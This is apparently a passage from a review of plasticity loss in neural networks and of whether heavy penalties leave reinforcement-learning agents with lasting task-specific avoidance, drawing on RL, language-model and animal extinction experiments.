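Researchers have proposed several explanations for lost plasticity. Many networks contain units that add up their weighted inputs and output the sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise. If the sum becomes negative for every input, the unit always outputs zero. Small changes to its incoming weights then don't affect the output, so gradient descent doesn't update them and the unit stays inactive. A unit whose sum is positive for every input causes a milder problem, because it only outputs a linear combination of its inputs and no longer helps the network represent more complex patterns.

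Most of the units in Dohare and colleagues' collapsed ant networks became inactive or nearly so. Abbas and colleagues also found fewer active units each time their agent returned to the game Alien. The gradients and weight changes shrank too, even though the agent's errors remained large. But *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks* (Lyle, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) showed that networks often lose plasticity without inactive units. In the maze experiments, Juliani and Ash found that the number of inactive units no longer predicted training performance once they accounted for weight size and other measures. Inactive units may therefore be partly a symptom of another change.

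A network can also lose the ability to tell situations apart. Its last hidden layer turns each input into a list of numbers, or features, and the output is a weighted sum of them. If two situations have almost the same features, the network cannot easily learn to value one and not the other. Researchers measure this loss by the rank of the features, which is roughly the number of independent ways they vary. Rank fell sharply in the ant networks. But according to Klein and colleagues, later work on agents trained from fixed datasets found that the link between rank and performance depends on the learning rate and the type of unit. Only a collapse to a very low rank reliably identified agents that had learned poorly.

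Growing weights can slow learning even when every unit is active. In a network with normalisation layers, multiplying all the weights by ten leaves the output almost unchanged, but an update of the same size now changes the weights by only a tenth as much relative to their size. The gradient is also ten times smaller, because any given change in the weights has a tenth of its former effect, so under plain gradient descent the relative change is a hundred times smaller. Adam, a widely used training algorithm, compensates for the size of the gradient, so its relative change is only ten times smaller. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (Lyle, Sokar and colleagues, 2025) describes this with an effective learning rate, which is η/‖θ‖² for gradient descent and η/‖θ‖ for Adam, where η is the ordinary learning rate and ‖θ‖ is the overall size of the weights.

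Lyle and colleagues tested this idea on a small network that learned addition modulo 117 from a fifth of all possible sums. Such networks soon memorise their training examples but may take far longer to get other sums right, a delay researchers call grokking. They kept the size of the weights constant and raised the learning rate at different times. The network then began to answer new sums correctly, even when the increase came after several hundred thousand steps at a rate too low for this to happen. Since the weights had not shrunk, the effective learning rate must have made the difference. Networks with layer normalisation also needed a way to stop the inputs to their attention layer from becoming too large.

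Another explanation is that the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, becomes too sharply curved. In a direction with curvature λ, a step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the minimum by about 1 − ηλ. If λ is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots by so much that the error grows. If the sharpest direction becomes 100 times as curved, training may need a learning rate 100 times smaller to remain stable, which slows progress in the other directions by the same factor. Lyle and colleagues (2023) found that gradient descent on a changing task produced much sharper curvature than random weight changes of the same size. Klein and colleagues point to evidence that curvature cannot be the only cause. A training method that reduces curvature helped an Atari agent less than resets did, even though the resets left the curvature higher.

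A sudden change of task can also damage a network through the training algorithm. Adam divides a running average of recent gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares. The average of the squares changes more slowly, so when tiny gradients suddenly become large, the updates are temporarily too large. With Adam's usual settings, and assuming the gradient stays constant after the change, they peak at about 6.6 times their normal size after 12 steps. The 2023 experiments showed that such a jump can switch off most of a network's units. Making the average of the squares respond faster and adding a larger constant to the denominator prevented the damage.

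The effective learning rate has the most direct support of these explanations, because changing it while keeping weight size fixed changes what networks learn. It does not explain every case. In 2023, Lyle and colleagues tested weight size, feature rank and the number of inactive units, and found that none of them consistently explained plasticity loss. Klein and colleagues consider constantly changing data and targets the most likely origin, and think that many updates per transition make the problem worse. They also note that recent research has moved from early overfitting, the original explanation for heavy priming, towards measurable changes inside the network.

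### Resets, regularisation and re-warming

A complete reset restores a network's ability to learn but also removes what it has learned. Off-policy agents can relearn much of this from their replay buffers, but if the buffer still holds old penalties, the new network could learn the same avoidance again. On-policy agents have no buffer to relearn from. A partial reset mixes the current weights θ with new random weights ψ, giving αθ + (1 − α)ψ, where α is between 0 and 1. The network may recover little plasticity if α is too high and may lose its skills if α is too low.

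Dohare and colleagues proposed a more selective method called continual backpropagation. It uses each unit's activity and the size of its outgoing weights to estimate how much the unit contributes to the next layer. From time to time, it resets the least useful unit by giving it new incoming weights and setting its outgoing weights to zero, so the reset unit at first has no effect on the output. In one image experiment, it reset about one unit in the last hidden layer every 200 updates. With this method and a small penalty on large weights, the ant kept improving throughout the 50 million steps of the constant-friction task.

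L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights, also helps without any resets. In the constant-friction task, it limited the decline, but the weights became so small that the ant could not settle on a good way of walking. A variant that pulls the weights towards their initial values instead of zero worked well in Juliani and Ash's mazes, as did shrinking the weights slightly and adding a little noise after every update. Resetting only the final layer did not solve the problem in any of the three kinds of maze experiment, so a remedy that works for an off-policy agent may fail for an on-policy one.

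Re-warming raises the effective learning rate again after it has fallen. Lyle and colleagues do this by holding the weights at their initial size and periodically increasing the ordinary learning rate. In an image task, they trained networks on 10% or 50% of the data and then on all of it. Re-warming removed the usual disadvantage of starting with partial data. Its effects in Atari were less consistent. When Rainbow made one update for every four steps of play, repeatedly raising and lowering the rate worked better than resets or a constant rate, but a single gradual decrease worked about as well. With more frequent updates, repeated re-warming made some agents unstable. Re-warming only during the first 40 million frames and then using a low, constant rate gave much better results.

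The success of a remedy does not by itself show that lost plasticity was the problem. Klein and colleagues note that resets may also improve exploration by changing which actions an agent overvalues. A reset could therefore make a penalised policy attempt a task again even if the old network had never lost its ability to learn.

### Language models

Language models are much larger than most of the networks in these experiments and learn from far more varied data. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) tested whether language models lose plasticity too. They trained models with 5 million to 314 million parameters, not counting those that represent individual tokens (words or parts of words). Each model learned from five billion tokens of English, then the same amount of Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German,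 Portuguese and Russian, before starting again with new English text.

After each cycle, the researchers trained a copy of the model on five billion tokens of Vietnamese, measured how quickly its errors fell, and discarded the copy. At first, further cycles helped most models learn Vietnamese, because some of what they had learned carried over, but eventually every model began to learn it more slowly. The two smallest started to decline after the first cycle, and one with 83 million parameters started after the seventh. The decline was fairly small. Even after it began to decline, the 27-million-parameter model, for example, still learned Vietnamese faster than it had after its first cycle, until it had seen about 320 billion tokens.

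Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues estimated that models start to lose plasticity after T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.83 blocks of five billion tokens, where P is the number of parameters. By this estimate, a model ten times as large can train for about 6.7 times as long before the loss begins. For a model with a billion parameters, the formula predicts that it begins after about 1.8 trillion tokens. This roughly matches separate findings that some models of this size are harder to fine-tune after training on more than two trillion. However, a billion parameters is well beyond the sizes they tested, and some of the models they tested did not fit the curve closely.

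Models also lost plasticity when they learned from a constant mixture of all eight languages, so the loss does not require abrupt changes of task. The researchers tested this only in models with 5 million to 27 million parameters. No single change inside the networks explained the results. In the 106-million-parameter model, the average weight became smaller between the eighth and twentieth cycles, while the model's ability to learn Vietnamese was already declining. The 12-million-parameter model had a more severe decline than the larger models, but its share of inactive units did not increase after the fifth cycle.

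These models only learned to predict text, but Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied reinforcement learning in a model with four billion parameters in *When RL Fails after SFT*. They first trained one version with 2 passes through a set of worked mathematics solutions and another with 32. The two versions were about equally accurate on 500 test problems, at 15.2% and 15.8%. After the same reinforcement learning, however, the 32-pass version had improved much less, both on mathematics and on other tasks.

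The cause may be partly a lack of exploration. The overtrained version was almost certain about each next token, and sampling several answers to a problem instead of one raised its success rate by only 11.2 percentage points, compared with 15.3 for the other version. Reinforcement learning therefore had fewer new successes to reward. But unlike the nearly certain policies in the bandit experiments, the overtrained version had larger gradients than the other version, even though its weights changed less. Liu and colleagues attribute this to sharper curvature. They improved later learning by averaging the weights with those of the original model and resetting the units most responsible for its excessive certainty. These changes moved the weights and also made the model less certain, so the improvement does not show which problem mattered more. The damage came from imitation before reinforcement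 learning began, so the experiment does not show that penalties would have the same effect.

### Whether penalties would make the problem worse

These experiments varied the number of updates, the order of tasks or the length of training, but none compared heavy penalties with lighter ones while keeping everything else the same. Some tasks included negative rewards. In Juliani and Ash's mazes, red jewels subtracted one point, and Dohare and colleagues' ant lost reward for using too much force. These penalties were the same for the agents that lost plasticity and the agents that did not, so they cannot explain the difference.

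A heavy penalty could still contribute to plasticity loss through its size. Klein and colleagues describe evidence that networks lose plasticity when they have to predict numbers far from zero, even if the task never changes. Suppose a value-based agent loses 10 points at every step of an endless task and has a discount factor of 0.99. It must learn to predict −10/(1 − 0.99), or −1,000. If its network's predictions start near zero, the error is very large and produces very large gradients, which can make the weights grow rapidly. The risk comes from the target's distance from zero, so a reward of +10 at every step, which gives a target of +1,000, would cause the same problem. Adding 10 to every penalised reward would bring the target to zero without changing any advantage.

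Ending the penalty could also cause damage. If each step earned 1 point instead of losing 10, the correct prediction would jump from −1,000 to 100. The increase in error could produce the oversized Adam updates that switch off units, just when the agent needs to relearn the task. Both risks apply mainly to agents with a value network. Bottman and Oblomkov's mathematics model used a simple average as its baseline, so it did not have to predict a large negative number.

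Even if penalties reduced plasticity, the result might not be a task-specific aversion. The language models became slower at learning Vietnamese, which was not part of their main training, and the ant's network lost much of its general capacity. Such damage should slow learning on both the control family and the penalised one.

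## Experiments that vary the earlier task or the size of the penalty

*Reset & Distill* (Ahn, Hyeon and colleagues, 2024) found that simulated robots' success on a new task depended heavily on which task they had learned before it. The damage from earlier training was therefore more selective than a general loss of plasticity.

### Damage that depends on the earlier task

The robots' tasks came from Meta-World, a benchmark in which a robot arm learns tasks such as pushing objects, closing windows and pressing buttons. Agents trained from scratch reached high success rates within three million steps on both push-wall, in which the arm pushes an object past a wall, and window-close. Ahn and colleagues then trained agents on sweep-into (sweeping an object into a hole), push-wall and window-close, in that order, for three million steps each. These agents completely failed to learn push-wall but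 then did much better on window-close. This happened with both soft actor-critic (SAC) and PPO.

The network did not fail at window-close, which suggests that it had not simply lost its ability to learn. During push-wall, the usual indicators of plasticity loss were mixed. Many units were inactive and the features had a low rank, but the weights were still changing a lot and the loss still had curvature in many directions. Four remedies, each aimed at a different indicator, left success on push-wall well below that of a fresh agent.

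Negative transfer occurs when an agent learns a second task worse after a particular first task than it would from scratch. To find out how common this was, Ahn and colleagues chose 24 tasks that fresh agents could learn and sorted them into eight groups by the first word of their names. They ran 780 two-task experiments, covering 39 pairings of groups with two algorithms and ten runs each. Negative transfer was generally worse with PPO than with SAC. With SAC, it was rare when a Plate task came either first or second. Push tasks caused little of it when they came first but were affected when they came second, and Sweep tasks both caused it and were affected by it. Tasks with similar names can be quite different, so the results are better evidence that the pair, the order and the algorithm matter than that any two kinds of task are incompatible.

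Ahn and colleagues largely eliminated negative transfer by resetting the network before each new task. They trained a fresh network on the task, then trained a second network to imitate it while rehearsing examples from earlier tasks. In a sequence chosen for severe negative transfer, ordinary PPO agents fell short of fresh agents by an average of 62 percentage points on each new task, and SAC agents by 50. With resets, the shortfall was 4 points for SAC and disappeared for PPO. A freshly reset SAC network struggled with push-wall again when it also received features from the network that stored the old skills, so old features could do harm even when the weights learning the new task were new.

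This damage is task-specific, but punishment did not cause it. Push-wall had the same rewards whether an agent learned it first or second, and the harmful experience was successful training on another task. The agents may have started push-wall with sweeping habits that kept them from trying the right movements, or their networks may have been poorly suited to learning it. A reset removes both problems, so it cannot show which one mattered. In an experiment on penalties, an agent might do badly on the penalised tasks because of what it learned in between, so the experiment would have to rule that out.

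### Rewards unrelated to behaviour

Another possible cause of damage is feedback that teaches the agent nothing useful. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (Schulz, 2026) tested this with pairs of identical copies of a small language model. Each copy played a game in which it answered A or B on each of two turns. One copy received a reward 90% of the time after "B, then A" and 10% of the time after anything else. The other received the same rewards in the same order, whatever it answered. Both then learned a new game with different answer tokens. The copy whose rewards had depended on its answers improved more in all eight pairs, by an average of 4 percentage points of expected reward. It had a similar advantage in a second experiment, where both copies trained on identical answers written in advance.

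Schulz also trained reference copies that did no reward learning in the first game. In a further set of runs, the twins with unrelated rewards improved by 0.56 points more than these reference copies (95% confidence interval −0.22 to 1.50). Unhelpful rewards therefore did little or no harm, and the difference between the twins came mostly from the benefit of useful rewards. Training lasted only 64 updates. The game also deducted 0.2 points for answering B on the first turn, but this penalty was the same for every copy that learned from rewards, and it still applied in the new game, so the experiment does not show what a heavier penalty would do.

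### Standing still in Pitfall

The Atari game Pitfall shows how even small penalties can stop an agent from exploring. The game has 255 rooms but only 32 treasures, and many actions lose the player points. *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) reports that earlier agents learned to stand still or move back and forth near the start. The only earlier agents to score above zero had learned from human demonstrations or were tested on a version of the game without randomness.

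Standing still scored zero, which was better than almost anything else these agents had tried. The maximum score under the same rewards is 112,000, so far better policies existed. Reward clipping may have made the penalties more powerful. Many Atari agents are trained with every reward clipped to between −1 and 1, so losing one point counts as much as finding a treasure worth thousands. In *First return, then explore* (2020), Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues note that clipping gives small rewards too much weight, and they rescaled the rewards instead.

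The Go-Explore algorithm separates exploration from learning a policy. It keeps an archive of the situations it has reached and the best route it has found to each. It repeatedly picks a situation, returns to it directly and takes random actions from there. It is more likely to pick situations it has rarely visited, but it can pick any of them. It can return to a situation even if the route there loses points, although the score can determine which of two routes to the same situation it keeps. After finding good routes, it uses reinforcement learning to train a policy that starts near the end of a route and then from gradually earlier positions. The policy therefore learns to collect the treasure before it learns the steps that lose points on the way there.

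In *Go-Explore*, the first version of the algorithm distinguished situations using shrunken images of the screen. It reached about 22 rooms in Pitfall but found no treasure. When it used the room number and the player's position instead, it explored all 255 rooms, and the final policies averaged 59,494 points. The 2020 version averaged 6,954 points with screen images alone, slightly above the human average of 6,463, and 102,571 with the extra information.

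Pitfall's penalties were the same throughout, so a positive score was possible despite them. Earlier agents stood still because they explored too little to discover this. But Pitfall does not isolate the effect of penalties, because its treasures are also very rare. The earlier agents had never learned to play well, and nobody removed the penalties to see whether they would start playing.

### When larger penalties help

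More negative reward can also improve learning. In *Effects of Sparse Rewards of Different Magnitudes in the Speed of Learning*, Vargas, Andjelic and Barati Farimani (2020) trained a simulated robot arm to slide a puck to a target (the FetchSlide task). The usual reward is −1 for each step the puck is off target and 0 when it is on target. They added further penalties at random steps. As these penalties became larger or more frequent, the robot's success rate rose and then fell. The best result came from an extra penalty of 5 on half of the off-target steps, and the second best from an extra penalty of 10 on 30% of them. These add an average of 2.5 and 3 points per off-target step, so the average penalty may have mattered more than the size of each one.

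The robot could not avoid the penalties by doing nothing, because inaction brought the same penalty as a failed attempt. The training method also treated about 80% of the sampled steps as successes, by replacing the intended target with the place the puck actually went, and gave them a reward of 0. Larger penalties on the other steps may have made successes easier to distinguish from failures.

Vargas and colleagues tested the finished policies without the extra penalties, and moderately penalised robots still did better than those trained with the usual reward. However, they used only one random seed for training, and the robots did no further learning after the penalties ended, so the result provides little evidence about relearning.

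A penalty can also help an agent explore when success is rare. In the game MountainCar, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* (2026) tested a version with a wider valley and a penalty of 1 for every step before the goal. The agent could then learn from every move, and exploration was no longer the main obstacle. Sending the car back to the start at random times, which can help agents explore, brought little benefit. This fits the extra exploration that Sun and colleagues saw after shifting rewards downwards. With a discount factor of 0.99, subtracting 1 from every reward is equivalent to starting with predictions of future reward that are 100 points higher.

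### Penalties for specific mistakes

Researchers in safe reinforcement learning use penalties to keep agents within limits, such as a maximum speed or a minimum distance from an obstacle. In *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024), standard agents with a penalty weight of 0.1 for breaking a constraint earned the highest return, about 5% more than agents with no penalty. Larger penalties made the agents' control signals change more slowly, and training did not converge with weights above 1. During evaluation, a filter corrected unsafe actions for all these agents.

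Some methods raise the penalty weight when an agent breaks its safety limit too often and lower it when the agent is within the limit. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) reports an experiment in which the weight adjusted very quickly and swung between extremes. The agent kept its safety costs under control but earned less reward in the long run. With a steadier weight, it could learn from the ordinary reward at every iteration. The agent may therefore have earned less because it spent less of its training learning from that reward, not because its avoidance outlasted the high penalties.

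A penalty may do less harm if it applies to a narrow mistake and the agent has a good alternative. In *On Reducing Undesirable Behavior in Deep Reinforcement Learning Models*, Carmel and Katz (2023) retrained agents to play Snake, in which a growing snake collects apples. The original agents sometimes turned away from an apple even when no obstacle was nearby. Carmel and Katz trained a classifier to recognise such moves and lowered the reward whenever it detected one. At the harshest setting, a reward of 1 became 0.1 and a reward of −1 became −10. The unwanted moves became about 93% less common, while performance fell by about 1.5%.

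The same method improved performance in two other systems. In a program that controls traffic lights, it reduced unwanted choices by about 89% and raised the reward, although agents with harsher penalties needed 30 to 40 more training iterations to converge. In a program that controls how fast a computer sends data, it reduced unwanted choices by about 60%, and harsher penalties generally led to higher rewards. These agents did not become broadly passive. But Carmel and Katz never made the penalised choices worthwhile again, so their results do not show how easily an agent would start making them.

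Avoidance can also fade when a designer wants it to last. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2016) showed that DQN, a standard value-based agent, kept returning to catastrophic states for as long as it continued to learn, even in simple tasks. Unlike an agent that stores a separate value for each situation, a neural network can forget a danger while it stays away from it, because training on safe situations also changes its predictions for dangerous ones. The proposed remedy was a second network that predicts danger and trains on a permanent store of dangerous examples.

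### What happened when a penalty ended

The experiment closest to a direct test is in *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder-Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Prasad, 2026). Prasad trained PPO agents with penalties and bonuses meant to produce behaviour resembling psychological disorders, then continued training without them. In one task, an agent in a small grid could reach a valuable goal through a corridor lined with lava, or a goal worth 15% as much by an open route of equal length. The penalty applied whenever lava was in view. As its weight rose from 0.01 to 0.3, the share of agents' choices that went to the valuable goal fell from 43% to zero. The agents still reached the other goal, so they had not stopped working altogether.

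The penalty had this effect only when it was linked to the risky route. When Prasad shuffled the penalties among situations, keeping their size and frequency the same, agents avoided the valuable goal at most 20% of the time, compared with 100% under the original penalty.

After Prasad removed the heaviest penalty and continued training, five agents chose the valuable goal 20% of the time on average, with a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 39 points. The same figures would result if one agent recovered fully and the other four not at all. Five agents that kept the penalty never chose the valuable goal. The results were the same in another task, where the short route to the goal crossed a tile that gave a shock. The safe route still earned a reward, so most agents kept taking it and did not learn that the other route had become better.

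Prasad then penalised the safe route and gradually reduced that penalty to zero. Afterwards, the agents chose the risky route 93% of the time in the lava task and 90% in the shock task. These averages and their confidence intervals are consistent with full recovery in 14 of 15 lava runs and 9 of 10 shock runs. Adding a reward for reaching the risky route had failed because the agents never went there to collect it. These results support the theory that an avoidant policy may need to be forced to try what it avoids before it can learn from a change in reward.

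Other changes in behaviour disappeared as soon as their cause did. A bonus for standing on a certain tile kept agents there 68% of the time while it lasted and 0% after Prasad removed it. The effects of a penalty could also disappear. When Prasad penalised agents for being away from lava, they moved close to it and often died. After that penalty ended, their death rate fell to zero, compared with 53% for agents still under the penalty. The agents near the lava kept experiencing the bad results of their behaviour, whereas the agents on the safe route got no such evidence against theirs.

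The lava experiment still does not show how much of the avoidance the old penalty caused. The most comparable unpenalised agents, which had the same network design, chose the valuable goal only 53% of the time, and the interval around 20% includes that figure. Some agents might have settled on the safe route without any penalty, and Prasad did not give unpenalised agents the same additional training. The forced attempts raised the rate of choosing the valuable goal well above 53%, so they may have done more than undo an aversion.

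The penalised agents had also trained under the penalty from the beginning. Many may never have learned to use the risky corridor, so their later avoidance could reflect a missing skill rather than a learned aversion. In a separate experiment, Prasad started with healthy agents and produced nearly complete avoidance with a quarter of the usual training. Removing the penalty from those agents would have been a better test of whether they returned to a route they had once known.

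### The missing penalty-reversal experiment

Each experiment here includes only some of the steps needed to test for a lasting, task-specific aversion: training agents on a family of tasks, penalising that family heavily, removing the penalty, and comparing their relearning with that of agents that had the same training without the penalty.

| Study | Penalty varied? | Further learning after the penalty ended? | Which of the four outcomes it measured |
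|---|---|---|---|
| Ahn and colleagues | No | No penalty to remove | Slow learning, compared with fresh agents |
| Schulz | No, only the link between answers and rewards | No, the small cost remained | Slow learning, compared with copies that did no reward learning |
| Ecoffet and colleagues, on earlier Pitfall agents | No | No | Declining the task, without a test of skill |
| Vargas and colleagues | Yes | No, only testing | None separately, only overall success |
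| Carmel and Katz | Yes | No | None separately, only unwanted moves and reward |
| Prasad | Yes | Yes | Declining the task, without a matched unpenalised control |

Researchers could adapt Prasad's grid to fill this gap. Agents would first learn to cross two risky corridors equally well, each with a safe alternative. Half would then receive a heavy penalty in one corridor, while the others continued training without it. After the penalty ended, both groups would receive the same further training. Other runs would swap the roles of the two corridors.

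The measure of recovery should not depend on when the experimenter stops training. *Beyond the Policy Gradient Theorem for Efficient Policy Updates in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2022) uses such a measure for a choice between two actions. It applies a number of updates in favour of one action, then counts how many opposite updates return the policy to its starting point. In the grid, the count could be the number of training steps before a penalised agent uses the corridor as often as an unpenalised one. Forcing some crossings, then training both groups on the same successful crossings, would help to distinguish between refusal, lost skill and slow learning.

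## Animal and human experiments on avoidance and extinction

Psychologists have often done an experiment with animals that is missing for trained policies. They teach an animal to avoid something painful, stop delivering the pain and measure how long the avoidance lasts. *Punishment* (Solomon, 1964) describes two ways of training a rat in an alley. In active avoidance, the rat has five seconds to run to the far end before a shock comes, and it learns to run. In passive avoidance, a rat that has been running to the far end for food now gets shocks instead, and it learns to stay at the start. A policy that declines a penalised task is more like the rat that stays at the start. The best-known experiments on persistence used active avoidance, but Solomon argued that similar principles govern both.

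### Dogs that kept jumping

Solomon, Kamin and Wynne (1953) trained dogs in a shuttle box, which has two compartments separated by a barrier. A signal came on, and ten seconds later the floor delivered a strong shock until the dog jumped into the other compartment. A dog that jumped within the ten seconds felt no shock. According to Solomon, many dogs needed only 5 to 15 trials in a shuttle box before they began to avoid the shock reliably.

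The experimenters then switched off the shock, so the dogs no longer needed to jump. Dogs kept jumping for 200 trials or more, and often jumped sooner after the signal than they had at the end of training.

*Overcoming Avoidance in Anxiety Disorders* (Dymond, 2019) explains why this persistence was a problem for two-factor theory, the leading theory of the time. The theory held that the dog comes to fear the signal because shock follows it, and then learns to jump because jumping ends the signal and relieves the fear. But a dog that always jumps in time keeps experiencing the signal without the shock. Those are the conditions for extinction, the decline of a conditioned response when the cue is no longer followed by the outcome, so the fear should fade and the jumping with it.

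Solomon and Wynne (1954) offered two explanations. One was that a well-trained dog jumps so soon after the signal that fear has no time to build up, and a reaction that doesn't occur cannot extinguish. If the dog is slow on one trial, it becomes afraid and jumps quickly on the next few. They called this the conservation of anxiety. They also suggested that very painful shocks cause a change that extinction can never completely reverse. This is hard to test, because whenever one extinction procedure fails, a longer or better one might still succeed.

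A simpler explanation is that the dog never finds out whether staying still brings a shock. It learned earlier that staying was dangerous and jumping was safe, and each new jump confirms only that jumping is safe. Dymond likewise describes avoidance in people as behaviour that prevents the experiences that would correct it. The policy in the attempt-or-decline model was in a similar position after its penalty ended.

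Fear can fade much faster in dogs that cannot avoid the shock. Kimmel, Kearns and Anderson, in *Extinction instead of incubation following classical aversive conditioning in dogs*, paired a tone with a 12-milliampere shock once in each of two dogs. The tone then raised the dogs' blood pressure, but this response disappeared after the experimenters played the tone several times without a shock. It came back four days later and disappeared again with further tones. The experiment used only two dogs, gave each one shock and measured a different response, so it cannot show how much of the persistence in the shuttle box came from jumping.

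### Blocking the response

Dogs may keep jumping because they never find out what happens when they stay. To make them stay, Solomon, Kamin and Wynne put a sheet of glass between the compartments on some trials, so the dogs had to stay where they were and no shock came. In another treatment, they shocked the dogs for jumping. Each treatment alone stopped only a minority of the dogs from jumping, but the two together stopped most of them.

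Punishing an avoidance response can make it stronger. Solomon reports that this usually happens at first if the punishment is the same kind of pain the animal learned to avoid. In an experiment Solomon describes, Carlsmith trained some rats to run from shock and others to run from a loud horn, then punished them for running. The rats stopped sooner if the punishment was different from what they had learned to avoid. A rat that runs from shocks and then gets a shock for running may take it as evidence that shocks are still a danger.

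Blocking an avoidance response without punishing it has become a standard treatment. In laboratory studies of people, the experimenter usually tells participants that they can no longer press the button that cancels a shock, or removes the on-screen sign that the button is available. The experimenter then presents the warning cue without the shock. Dymond reports that this procedure reliably extinguishes avoidance in people and other animals. He also describes its clinical counterpart, exposure with response prevention, as the most effective treatment for obsessive-compulsive disorder. For example, a patient who fears infection touches something dirty and does not wash.

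The improvement may not last once participants can avoid again. In a 2015 experiment that Dymond reviews, Vervliet and Indekeu found that fear ratings and avoidance both rose again when participants regained the ability to press the button. Participants may have learned only that the cue was safe while the button was missing. In a similar experiment two years later, however, Vervliet and colleagues found that avoidance did not recover in a later session. A test of whether response prevention has worked therefore has to restore the option to avoid, as Prasad did by gradually removing the penalty on the safe route.

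Experimenters can also end avoidance by delivering shocks that no response can prevent, and continuing until the person or animal stops trying. Dymond points out that the fear remains. Avoidance stops because it no longer works, not because the person or animal has learned that the danger has gone.

### How an extinguished response returns

Much of the original learning can survive even when extinction seems complete. *From Extinction Learning to Anxiety Treatment* (Carpenter, Pinaire and Hofmann, 2019) gives the usual explanation that extinction creates a second memory, in which the cue is safe, and that this memory inhibits the first. Context then helps determine which memory controls behaviour. In the terms used for trained policies, extinction normally suppresses the old response instead of erasing it. The main evidence is that the response can return without any new pairing of cue and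 shock.

Renewal is the return of an extinguished response outside the context of extinction. It can happen where the animal first learned the fear or in a new place, and in people even having drunk coffee can count as a new context. In *A novelty-retrieval-extinction paradigm leads to persistent attenuation of remote fear memories*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2020) put mice in a chamber and paired a tone with a foot-shock five times. Thirty days later, they began two daily sessions of playing the tone without shock in another chamber. They measured fear by how long the mice froze (stood motionless). When 11 mice then returned to the first chamber, they froze more at the tone than they had at the end of extinction (p = 0.008, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference this large less than 1% of the time).

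Time alone can have the same effect, which psychologists call spontaneous recovery. Haubrich, Machado and colleagues (2017), in *Enhancement of extinction memory by pharmacological and behavioral interventions*, put rats back for 30 minutes in a chamber where they had received shocks. The rats froze little in a test the next day. Separate groups of six to nine rats had a second test 7, 14, 21 or 28 days later. Fear had not returned after 7 or 14 days, but it had after 21 and 28, so a two-week follow-up would have missed its return.

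In reinstatement, the painful event occurs again without the cue, and the response to the cue comes back. Huang and colleagues extinguished eight other mice's fear of a tone, then gave them five shocks without the tone. The next day, the mice froze more at the tone than they had at the end of extinction (p = 0.028), although it had not been paired with shock again.

Spontaneous recovery is common enough in people that researchers use it as a laboratory model of relapse after therapy. *A systematic review of spontaneous recovery in human fear conditioning* (Anderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found 4,655 records and included 242 articles. Most of the studies tested participants about 24 hours after extinction, and the review suggests that this delay may produce the strongest effects. In the rats, fear took about three weeks to return, but the rat and human studies used different cues and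 measures. Evidence that recovery differs between patients and healthy people was clearer for post-traumatic stress disorder than for anxiety.

Anderson and colleagues did not combine the results into one estimate. The studies had different aims and measures, and nearly all tested a unique treatment, such as a drug or a change in sleep, so they cannot show how much fear typically returns without intervention. Researchers also calculate recovery in several ways, which lets them choose a measure that suits their hypothesis. The review excluded studies that used only avoidance learning, so it provides evidence about fear but not about how often people start avoiding again.

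Haubrich and colleagues also found more direct evidence that both memories survive. A memory seems to become unstable for a while after an animal recalls it, and the brain needs to make new proteins to store it again. The researchers put rats back in the chamber for three minutes and then gave some of them a drug that blocks protein production. The next day, rats given the drug were less afraid than those given an inactive injection if they had not been through extinction, and more afraid if they had. The drug seems to have damaged the fear memory in the first case and the safety memory in the second, after which the old fear came back.

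Quick relearning is another sign that a memory has survived. In a further experiment, the researchers extinguished rats' fear and then gave them a weak shock after each of several tests. In rats given an inactive injection, one shock brought the fear back. This resembles the relearning test that can show whether a penalised policy has lost a skill or only suppressed it. But the experiment had no group of rats that had never learned the fear, so it does not show how much faster relearning was than initial learning.

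An extinguished response doesn't always return. A tone that rats have learned to fear normally makes them avoid shocks more vigorously. In *Pavlovian Extinction and Recovery Effects in Aversive Pavlovian to Instrumental Transfer*, Campese, Kim and colleagues (2017) extinguished rats' fear of such a tone, which weakened this effect. The effect did not recover after a week, or when the rats received two shocks just before the test. The researchers also ran the test in a different chamber from the extinction, which should have made the effect more likely to return.

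### Whether the old memory can be weakened

Some researchers have tried to change the original memory during the unstable period after recall. They present the cue once as a reminder, then begin extinction soon afterwards, hoping that the animal or person will store the old memory again with the information that the cue is safe. Carpenter and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which this procedure reduced the return of fear in people more than ordinary extinction did. The average difference was small to moderate (0.40 standard deviations), and results varied between studies.

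The procedure has worked less well on old memories. Huang and colleagues tried to improve it by letting mice explore an unfamiliar arena for five minutes, two hours before the reminder. They tested for spontaneous recovery, renewal and reinstatement in separate groups of 9 to 12 mice, and found no significant return of fear in any group. Fear came back within a month in mice that had only the reminder or only the new arena.

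The researchers concluded that the original fear memory was no longer intact. Their evidence is suggestive, but with groups this size they could have missed a small return of fear, and they did not test how quickly the mice could relearn the fear. A procedure that built a much stronger safety memory might produce the same results without changing the original memory.

Age and sex also affect whether extinguished fear returns. *Age-specific sex effects in extinction of conditioned fear in rodents* (Malik, Park and Kim, 2023) reviews experiments on 18-day-old rats. After extinction, males showed no renewal, spontaneous recovery or reinstatement, while females showed all three. Extinction at that age may erase the fear memory in males. In another study in the review, shocks reinstated fear in three-month-old mice but not in eleven-month-old ones. The usual rule that extinction leaves the old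 memory in place therefore has exceptions, even within one species.

An extinguished fear response may stay suppressed without any change to the original fear memory. In rats that had been through extinction, Haubrich and colleagues prevented spontaneous recovery with three-minute visits to the chamber 7, 14 and 21 days after the first test. The same visits did not reduce fear in rats that had not been through extinction, so they seem to have maintained a safety memory that extinction had already formed.

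### Whether avoidance keeps fear alive

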